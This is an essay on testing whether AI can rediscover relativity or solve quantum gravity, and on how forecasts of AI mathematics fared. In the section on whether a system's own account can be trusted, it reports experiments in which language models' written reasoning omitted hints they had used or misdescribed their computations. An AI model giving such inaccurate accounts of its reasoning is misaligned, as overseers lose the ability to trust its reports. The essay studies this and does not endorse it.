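| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Earlier events recalled | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
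| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 36% |

Most of the science questions have four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. A small modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 52%. Some of the difference comes from the style of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in old-fashioned English, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the modern models did worse. Even so, a model that does no better than chance on school science is too weak to be expected to rediscover relativity.

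### The Einstein Test

In 2026, the computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues proposed stricter rules, called the Einstein Test. Developers first submit a description of their system and how they train it. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough, without the developers knowing in advance which one, and assembles the knowledge available just before it. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were facing, but don't point out clues that look important only in hindsight.

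The system can also ask for experimental results. The experts provide them if scientists of the period had or could have obtained them. Otherwise the system may design a different experiment, and the experts have somebody carry it out. The run ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. To pass, the system must give an answer that is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

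Keeping the breakthrough secret stops developers from training for it, as Hla did with his contradictions, and accepting only one final answer stops them from choosing the best of many. But Harel and his colleagues don't specify some important details, including how much time a system gets and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The test would also be expensive, because each breakthrough has its own cutoff and may require training a large model from scratch.

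### Leaks, hints and repeated attempts

Even careful researchers struggle to keep later knowledge out of the training data. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can slip in when a catalog gives the wrong date or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had picked up the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from journals that the library had dated by their first issue.

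Hla's models have a similar problem. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard GPT-1900 included some text from after 1900, so he made a stricter version. He based his physics reasoning models on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose card lists further training on physics texts from before 1905, some of which may date from after 1900. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits and absorbs energy in separate amounts. Training on text about this proposal would have made it much easier for a model to reach the idea that light comes in pulses.

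Researchers can look for leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. All three models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, shows that such a drop doesn't rule out leaks. Other models trained on older texts showed a similar drop after 1840 even when their training texts continued past that year, and one had been trained on a collection that contained the test text itself. Direct questions are also weak evidence when a model remembers little. GPT-1900 could recall only 5.6% of the events it was supposed to know about, so its training texts could have included many later events that it couldn't recall.

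The prompt can also reveal part of the answer. Einstein had to realize for himself that he should start with the person in the elevator, but Hla's prompt supplied this step. Hassabis's cutoff has a similar effect, because a model that had read everything up to 1911 would already have special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and the idea behind the elevator, which he published in 1907. However, Einstein published in German, and all three teams trained their models on English.

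Repeated attempts can make a weak model look capable. If a model has probability p of producing an acceptable answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Researchers who publish only the best answer can therefore make a model that fails 99 times out of 100 look impressive. So a report of a rediscovery needs to include how many attempts the researchers made and how many versions of the model they tried.

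Scoring isn't always easy even when the answer is known. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects moving through the ether get shorter. His explanation fits the result, and his equations for moving objects reappear in special relativity, but Einstein's theory doesn't need an ether. A model that gave Lorentz's answer might pass if the judge compared equations, but would fail if the judge looked for Einstein's idea. Hla has also trained a model, *GPT-1905*, on data that includes text about Lorentz's theory, so it could produce some of those equations from memory.

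Other researchers avoid old texts. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes the technical terms from known discoveries and presents them to modern models as puzzles. This allows tests of strong models, though a strong model may recognize a disguised discovery. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes tests in invented universes, where remembering real physics doesn't help. But the people who invent these universes may choose laws that are easier to find than nature's.

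### What passing or failing would show

Suppose a method of training AI that can produce major new theories would pass a relativity test free of leaks and hints half the time, and a method that can't would pass 2% of the time. A pass would then be very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 25. Now suppose leaks and hints turn 30% of the failures into passes. The two probabilities become 65% and 31%, and the ratio drops to about 2. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to how the researchers ran the test than to how impressive the answer sounds.

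A clean pass would show that an AI system can come up with new assumptions about space and time, as general relativity required. The proofs of 2026 don't show this, because the systems mostly worked on mathematical statements that people had already written down. But a system could pass and still lack many other human abilities, and it wouldn't meet Deutsch's condition if the testers had chosen the problem. The model that passed would also have no information from after 1911, so a forecaster would have to infer that the same training method would work as well on modern knowledge.

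Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack either the ability or the data. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the problem is ability. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by generalizing from examples, and couldn't deduce its assumptions from anything else. Einstein had to make a "jump" from experience to new assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but he calls it "structurally incapable" of making the jump.

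Results since May 2026 suggest this claim is too strong. According to 张, Mullainathan regards the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. If he is right, models can already make small conceptual advances, but it is unclear whether they can make much larger ones.

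GPT-1900's failures can't show whether Zahavy is right, because a model that small would have failed either way. It would be more informative to start with discoveries that several people made independently, since the knowledge of the time was clearly sufficient for those. A good example, from Heeffer, is the law of how light bends on entering water or glass, which Thomas Harriot, Willebrord Snell and René Descartes each found within a span of about 26 years. If a model can't find that law from the texts of 1600, we would learn almost nothing more from its failure to find relativity.

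Comparing Talkie with a model trained on modern text helps to separate ability from data. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did about as well on language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and roughly half of the overall gap disappeared when they removed questions about things that didn't exist in 1930. Scanning errors probably account for some of the rest. In another of their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

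Better scans would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might make up some of the difference, as long as researchers kept later mathematics out of the problems. Otherwise, a failure would mostly be evidence about models at the 2022 level. The strongest models of 2026 can't be tested this way because their training data already includes the answer.

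## Quantum gravity as a test of general intelligence

The judges of a rediscovery test already know the right answer. Nobody knows the right theory of quantum gravity, so an AI that found it couldn't have learned it from its training data, but physicists would have no known answer to compare it with. This problem became practical in November 2026, when a physicist published a theory he had developed with an OpenAI model.

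### Why the problem is still open

Quantum theories of the other forces describe particles in a spacetime that stays fixed. In general relativity, matter and energy bend spacetime itself, which is why the same approach fails for gravity, as iMagazine's *Nie, fizycy nie ogłosili właśnie teorii wszystkiego* (2026) explains. Physicists can get part of the way by treating gravity as small ripples on a flat background. They call the smallest possible ripples gravitons. The strength of the interactions between gravitons grows with their energy E, roughly as

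(E / E_P)², where E_P = √(ħc⁵ / G)

Here G is Newton's constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The Planck energy, E_P, is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where one GeV is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass.

The method works well at low energies. Physicists refine its answers step by step, and for pure gravity the second refinement produces infinities. They can remove these only by adding new constants to the theory, which would have to be measured, and later refinements need more and more of them. Near the Planck energy all of these constants matter, so the method no longer predicts anything.

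String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. This removes the infinities from the usual approximations, but physicists still have no complete definition of the theory for a universe like ours. Loop quantum gravity builds space out of discrete grains, and its supporters have struggled to show that the grains reproduce Einstein's equations on large scales. Both approaches are decades old, and no experiment has distinguished between them. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches 13,600 GeV, about a quadrillionth of the Planck energy.

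### The paper of 25 November 2026

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity for empty four-dimensional spacetime. Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford University and, according to Faisal's *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (2026), also works on OpenAI's reasoning team.

Chandrasekaran starts with two events, one later than the other. Light spreading out from the earlier event traces a cone in spacetime, and light converging on the later event traces another. The region between the cones is a causal diamond. The gravitational field on the cones determines what happens inside, so he works only with the cones. He solves the constraints that Einstein's equations impose there, turns the remaining free data into quantum variables, and then glues neighboring diamonds together into a larger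 spacetime.

One claim is that a calculation involving gravitons gives a finite answer where the usual method gives an infinite one. A simple integral shows how this can happen. The integral of e^(−Gx) from zero to infinity is 1/G. But if we first expand e^(−Gx) in powers of G, as 1 − Gx + G²x²/2 − …, every term has an infinite integral. Chandrasekaran says the infinities in gravity likewise come from expanding in powers of G too early.

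He also claims that a causal diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and that its area can therefore take only certain separate values. For the entropy of a large black hole, which measures how many states it has, he gets

S = s + (106/45) log s

where s is the black hole's area divided by 4Għ, in units where c is 1. The first term is the standard formula from the 1970s, and the second matches a 2012 result by Ashoke Sen. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same term from the low-energy theory. Finally, he derives Einstein's equations, with a first quantum correction, as the low-energy limit.

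The theory doesn't yet include matter. Chandrasekaran also defers a full calculation of how two gravitons scatter off each other, which he calls an important test. He writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. He doesn't specify which calculations and proofs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared the paper and said he was grateful that the company had people talented enough to solve such important problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the work as progress toward a deeper understanding of the universe. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had asked David Deutsch whether solving quantum gravity would convince him that a model was generally intelligent.

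### What other physicists found

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

Some of Oppenheim's objections apply to any attempt to turn general relativity into a quantum theory by making its variables quantum. Position times momentum equals momentum times position in classical physics but not in quantum theory, so one classical theory can lead to several conflicting quantum theories. Oppenheim thinks Chandrasekaran's way of solving the constraints on the cones looks sound, but he expects other ways of solving them to give different results. He also sees good reasons to think that imposing the constraints after making the variables quantum would give yet another theory.

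Chandrasekaran concedes part of this. In a later version of his paper, he says that two theories with the same finite results and the same classical limit could still predict different probabilities for the same measurement. He doesn't know whether the symmetries of general relativity would rule out all but one such theory, or whether imposing the constraints later would change the answer.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory from the literature and then check what the paper did about each.

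| What the paper does about the obstacle | Number |
|---|---|
| Solves it | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Doesn't mention it | 7 |
| Total | 21 |

The one solved obstacle was minor, and the solution was a standard trick. Oppenheim, who has a rival theory in which spacetime isn't quantum, published the agents' work but says he hasn't checked every detail. The total depends on how Claude divided up the literature, and it counts a small technical problem the same as a fatal one. Nobody has published the same count for string theory or loop quantum gravity, so we can't tell whether one out of 21 is unusually bad.

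His more specific objection is stronger evidence, because another critic examined the same step and reached a similar conclusion. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examines the claim that a causal diamond has finitely many states. Chandrasekaran measures the size of a diamond with a "gravitational clock", which records how far light travels along the cone before reaching the corner where the two cones meet. Gravitational waves distort the cone and increase the reading. Chandrasekaran counts only the states whose reading stays below a limit, so he has to show that such states exist and that their number is finite.

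Mogni doubts that any such states exist. The reading depends on the square of the distortion, and the uncertainty principle prevents the distortion from being close to zero everywhere at once. As we look at the cone in finer detail, the smallest possible reading grows without limit, and no states remain. Mogni proves this only for a simplified version of the theory, and conjectures that the full version has the same problem.

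Chandrasekaran had kept the level of detail fixed while raising the limit on the reading. Mogni uses the fraction N/(L + N) to show why it matters which quantity grows first. The fraction goes to 0 if L grows while N stays fixed, but it goes to 1 if N grows first.

The argument that there aren't infinitely many states has a different gap. It relies on a sum in which every state contributes at least some positive amount c and at most 1, so

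c × number of states ≤ sum ≤ number of states

The sum can be finite only if the number of states is finite, so assuming a finite sum assumes the conclusion. Oppenheim had made the same complaint three days earlier.

Neither critic showed that the claim is false, but the discrete areas and part of the black hole work depend on it. In the later version, Chandrasekaran says a fully rigorous proof of one property of the clock "remains to be done".

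Other physicists were mostly unimpressed. According to 张, who summarises a *Business Insider* report, the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist at Chicago State University, said some of the ideas overlapped with earlier work and the paper made no new testable predictions. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought it did make some progress, but that a similar paper would have attracted much less attention before AI.

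### Results in physics that are easier to judge

AI has also contributed to physics results that are much easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes one about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Four academic physicists and OpenAI showed that a kind of gluon interaction that many physicists had expected never to happen can happen under special conditions. The physicists had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 simplified their formulas, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists verified it.

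The special conditions don't occur in ordinary spacetime, so no experiment can test this formula either. That hardly matters, because the formula follows from an accepted theory of gluons and a specialist can check it by calculation. The group also extended the work to gravitons with GPT-5.2's help. They didn't need a theory of quantum gravity, because the infinities appear only in the later refinements and physicists agree on how to calculate up to that point.

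Few people are qualified to check even results like these. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* (2026), Krys says he is usually unable or reluctant to comment on AI's scientific advances because physicists specialise so narrowly during their doctorates.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist spending a year at OpenAI, worked on a harder problem. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of every known force except gravity, treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Physicists like to define a quantum theory precisely by replacing spacetime with a grid and making the grid finer. When a theory treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, the obvious grids either add particles that don't exist or break a symmetry the theory needs. Martin Lüscher had found a solution for simple forces like electromagnetism, and Craig proposed a way to extend it.

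Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) quotes Craig calling GPT-6 Astra essential to the result. Craig's strategy went through several rounds of work with Astra and outside experts before they arrived at a proof led by Astra. Woit thought this result was more interesting for fundamental physics than other recent AI work, so his low opinion of Chandrasekaran's paper wasn't a general dislike of physics done with AI.

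Craig's claim is a mathematical statement about a theory that experiments have supported for decades, so a correct proof would settle it. Chandrasekaran's paper contains mathematical statements too, and specialists found gaps in them within days. But even if he closed every gap, physicists still wouldn't know whether his theory describes the real universe.

### Does quantum gravity require general intelligence?

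A definition of AGI based on quantum gravity works only if the problem requires general intelligence and people can tell when a system has solved it. The version that Deutsch accepted also relies on the system's own account of how it solved the problem.

The physicists who work on quantum gravity are all generally intelligent, but so are people who couldn't solve it. We therefore can't infer much from their intelligence about what the problem requires. Solving it doesn't seem to require hearing, remembering what a user said last week or running a shop. The systems that proved the great theorems of 2026 came from companies whose models were still unreliable at practical work. If a similar system solved quantum gravity but kept those weaknesses, it would refute the definition, just as Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's claim about chess.

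Solving quantum gravity would be better evidence of broad ability than proving another theorem, because no program can check theories of quantum gravity the way Lean checked AlphaProof's attempts. A system would have to decide for itself which ideas were promising, with little feedback, and AI was still weak at that sort of judgment in autumn 2026.

How strongly solving quantum gravity would indicate general intelligence depends on how many theories are mathematically consistent. If only one is, an AI could find it by generating candidates and checking them, which is close to what AI already does well. If many are, it would need judgment about physics to choose among them. Even then, it might have poor judgment outside physics.

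Even if Chandrasekaran's theory turned out to be right, we couldn't say that Astra had solved quantum gravity, because he published the paper under his own name and didn't say which steps came from Astra.

### Could anyone tell that a system had solved it?

*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) points out that physicists test theories rather than prove them. General relativity first explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, a drift of about 43 arcseconds per century, without any adjustable numbers. It also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory.

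Theories of quantum gravity make different predictions. Chandrasekaran and Sen get 106/45 for the coefficient of log s in the entropy formula, while a calculation in loop quantum gravity gives −3/2 for a closely related quantity. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, s is about 10⁷⁷ and log s is about 177, so the corrections are roughly +420 and −270. Nobody could detect a difference of several hundred in a number with 78 digits.

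The most hopeful reply is that a theory might explain measurements we already have, as general relativity explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. The Standard Model contains about twenty constants, such as the strengths of the forces, that physicists can measure but not derive. A theory of quantum gravity that gave the right values for several of them, with nothing to adjust, would convince many physicists without a new accelerator. But a correct theory might not predict these constants, and a theory that leaves out matter, like Chandrasekaran's, can't predict them.

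Physicists have also proposed laboratory experiments to test whether gravity can entangle two small objects, meaning link their quantum states. A positive result would count heavily against theories like Oppenheim's, in which gravity isn't quantum. It wouldn't show whether string theory or loop quantum gravity was right.

So the paper of 25 November should barely have changed the forecaster's estimate. Suppose she started with a 20% probability that transformative AI was near, and thought such a paper had a 95% chance of appearing if it was and an 80% chance if it wasn't. The paper would raise her estimate only to 23%. She could update again if physicists accepted the theory years later, but by then she would have lost much of the lead time.

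Judging such papers may also get harder as AI makes them easier to write. Mathematicians can use Lean to check a long proof, but physicists have to read a new theory themselves or trust other AI models to referee it, as Oppenheim partly did. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit says theoretical physics has no mechanism for recognising and suppressing bad work, and he fears that AI-written papers will overwhelm the field.

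### Would the system's own account show how it did it?

Deutsch's condition is useful only if the system's story is accurate, and experiments show that language models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Another Anthropic team traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one.

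Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more accurately. Still, a correct theory of gravity wouldn't show that the model had accurately described how it found the theory.

People have the same weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right. They gave other reasons, such as the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the pair's position. If Deutsch would accept Einstein's story despite this, it seems unfair to require a perfect one from a machine.

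Researchers can also check a machine's account of how it reached a theory in ways they could never check Einstein's. They could save everything the model wrote, which for Chandrasekaran's paper would be part of about 400 million tokens. The written reasoning might leave things out, as it did in the experiment with hints, so they could also test it. If the account described an idea as decisive, they could restart the model from an earlier point without that idea and see whether it still reached the theory.

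These checks would help explain how the system solved the problem more than why it chose it. In most cases so far, somebody has told the system which problem to work on. Chandrasekaran presents the paper's aims as his own and Astra as a collaborator on calculations and proofs, so even a perfect theory would have fallen short of what Deutsch asked for.

### Would agreed criteria repair the test?

Oppenheim wants physicists to agree on tests for any proposed theory before the next one appears, and suggests three questions:

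- Does the theory give the right entropy for black holes by counting their microscopic states?
- Does it have the symmetry of general relativity, so that its predictions don't depend on how we label points in spacetime?
- Does it turn into general relativity in the classical limit?

Oppenheim thinks Chandrasekaran's paper fails all three. It gets the entropy without counting microscopic states and assumes the symmetry as an axiom. Its argument for the classical limit relies on an operator that the paper never constructs. He would also like supporters of every approach to publish a list of its unsolved problems, as he has done for his own.

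Such criteria would help catch false alarms early, and a company couldn't easily change them after announcing a result. They are much less useful for identifying the right theory. String theorists have counted the states of certain idealized black holes since 1996, and loop quantum gravity can match the standard entropy formula by adjusting one constant. Neither group has persuaded the other, and two incompatible theories could both pass all three tests.

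The criteria could also be very hard to meet, even for a correct theory. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory that now describes every force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, says that any physicist would be happy with their theory, but that mathematicians wanted a proof that the quantum version exists. OpenAI has since worked on this problem. Physicists could accept the theory without such a proof because experiments supported it. They have no comparable experiments for quantum gravity, so they would have to rely much more on the mathematics.

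A forecaster could still use a milestone like "an AI produces a theory that passes Oppenheim's three tests, and independent specialists accept the proofs". Specialists might be able to check this within a year or two, whereas nobody can say how long it would take to find out whether the theory is true. But the milestone would be mainly mathematical, so a system might reach it without the physical judgment that made quantum gravity seem a better test than proving a theorem.

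## What forecasters expected and how they revised

The proofs of 2026 settled many forecasts about mathematics, though nobody can yet score a forecast about quantum gravity. AI researchers, superforecasters and bettors had all made mathematics forecasts, often alongside forecasts about AI's wider effects.

### Forecasts before the proofs

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to do each of 39 tasks. The typical answer was 27 years, or about 2050, for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. It was 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house and 19 for writing a high-quality machine-learning paper.

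The surveyed researchers also forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They therefore expected AI to solve the great problems of mathematics at about the same time as it overtook people at everything else. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, but AI had not solved any landmark problem, so forecasts of human-level AI can change a lot without such a solution.

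The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving about 10% or less.

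Many of the optimists cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it first, only a few months off his estimate. The pessimists often argued that language models couldn't do such creative work and that researchers would need an entirely new design, but general-purpose language models solved two of the problems in 2026.

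Some forecasts were low mostly because of the question's rules for counting a problem as solved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay institute recognized the solution. Clay waits two years after publication, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline. Mayland's 2% will therefore almost certainly count as a good forecast, even though AI solved two Millennium problems before 2027 began.

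Experts on the same panel gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a scenario of rapid AI progress.

These numbers limit how much the panel should have expected to learn from a solved problem. Suppose AI solves a Millennium problem in every future in which it becomes a technology of the millennium. Since the panel gave a solution a 60% chance, learning of one would raise the chance that AI becomes such a technology from 32% to 32/60, or 53%. If some of those futures contain no solution, the rise is smaller. The calculation is rough, because the 60% is a median and the 32% is an average, but it shows that the experts thought AI could well solve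 a great problem without transforming the world.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had several questions about the Millennium problems. In November 2025, users answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave a 38% chance, a forecast that looks good now that AI has solved Navier–Stokes. Only 21 people had answered a related question, and their combined forecast was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in December 2059 and P versus NP resolved in September 2072.

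Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and had moved to 2035 just before the proof. Häggström reports that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

| When | Forecast date of a proof |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | December 2059 (Metaculus, 21 forecasters) |
| July 2026 | 2040s (Metaculus) |
| October 2026 | 2050 (Tao) |
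| Mid-November 2026 | 2035 (Metaculus) |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge announced the proof |

If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The Metaculus date kept moving in the same direction, which suggests that its users reacted too slowly to each new result. But the 2059 date comes from a different question than the later dates. Mowshowitz also warns that many users leave old forecasts in place, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though he doesn't think it was close to 2026.

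Other forecasts were just as late. When 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), their median forecast was December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem without human help and publish the result in a journal. The Riemann proof doesn't meet this higher bar because Alpöge steered Claude. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that one couldn't be sure of such things anymore.

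### Scoring two of the misses

A common way to score a forecast is to charge the forecaster a penalty that depends on p, the probability she gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −log₂ p

A forecaster who gave 100% to the right outcome gets no penalty, and one who gave it 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit. In the long run, forecasters keep their total penalty lowest by giving the probabilities they believe.

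In wave 13 of LEAP, after AI had solved Navier–Stokes, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 (Williams). When the Riemann hypothesis was proved, that forecast received a log-score penalty of 3.3 bits. The superforecasters almost certainly were not applying Clay's two-year rule, because no new solution could have met it by the end of 2026.

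Claude did much worse. It estimated a 0.05% chance that an effort like the successful one would prove the hypothesis within 40 days, which gives a penalty of 11 bits, and it called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, which the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted.

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.05% chance is penalized 7.6 bits more than one who gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first forecaster's penalty is almost zero and the second's is 0.15 bits. The more confident forecaster would therefore need to be right on about 50 other such forecasts to make up for one miss. A single miss is weak evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It is stronger evidence against a forecast of 0.05%, since an event with that chance should happen once in 2,000 times.

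Even the late Metaculus date implied a higher chance than Claude gave. If a proof had an even chance of arriving within nine years, at a constant rate, that rate was about 7.7% a year, or 0.8% over 40 days. That figure covers every attempt on the problem, while Claude was judging just one. But according to Mowshowitz, when Claude reviewed its answer, it decided that its biggest error was ignoring the evidence in the question itself, since people rarely ask about such a specific effort unless something has happened.

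Claude's mistake is more interesting because AI is now good at ordinary forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published the day before the proof, Alexander (2026) says that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions and that general models like Claude are about six months behind. A good record on elections and economic figures may not carry over to unprecedented events, but one exchange can't establish this, especially one that Wildeford posted because the answer was so wrong.

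Scoring only the forecasts that failed would also be unfair. Earlier, 73 Metaculus users had given a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem before July 2025, on clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. No AI did, so their log-score penalty was about 0.01 bits.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

The best-documented disagreement about AI and mathematics is a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They had argued in November 2021 about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before AI became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt and less predictable change.

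Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a question that would resolve soon and on which they disagreed, and they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem.

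If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of no gold was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Unusually, Christiano also wrote down in advance how losing would change his views. He said his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very abruptly, might rise from 30% to 50%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, and gold would have raised his 2040 estimate to 40%, then four years without it should have lowered that estimate from 25% to about 24%.

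In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, traders on prediction markets had thought this unlikely. Earlier that year, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about the bet, had put the chance above 80%, so their confidence had fallen before the contest. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, although he was right about the hardest problem, which neither model solved.

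The bet settled very little about the larger disagreement. Christiano had said beforehand that it mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extrapolate. He expected continuous progress mainly in areas where many people were investing heavily, and few were investing in automated proofs in 2021. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. By the end of the bet, one commenter had lost track of which theories of AI progress had led to it.

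The result also depended on the problems that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was exceptionally hard. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad has had as many problems at or below that difficulty. With a more typical set, which would have had two hard problems, both models might have won silver and Christiano might have gained an eighth of a bit. Epoch AI thinks the main advance was in reliability, because each model had one submission and wrote five complete proofs in ordinary language without a checker like Lean.

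Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been much further off than Christiano. In 2021, his PhD adviser asked him to predict how well AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. He guessed 30% on MATH, a test far easier than the Olympiad, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### What people changed after the Riemann proof

Betting on whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis jumped as soon as Alpöge announced the proof. Williams prints a chart of one market in which the jump makes the date obvious without a label. The Metaculus forecast had already moved from the 2040s to 2035 before the proof, so the August result on the zeros and the proofs of September and October are more likely causes of that revision.

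The change in betting on P versus NP is harder to attribute. The writer Patrick McKenzie reported that a real-money market on whether somebody would resolve the problem before 2028 had gone from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which raised the odds by a factor of at least 19. The Riemann proof and Anthropic's separation of VP and VNP both came during that week. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes VP versus VNP as a problem computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP. Its resolution was therefore an obvious reason to expect progress on P versus NP, and the market's price alone can't show how much of the rise came from each result.

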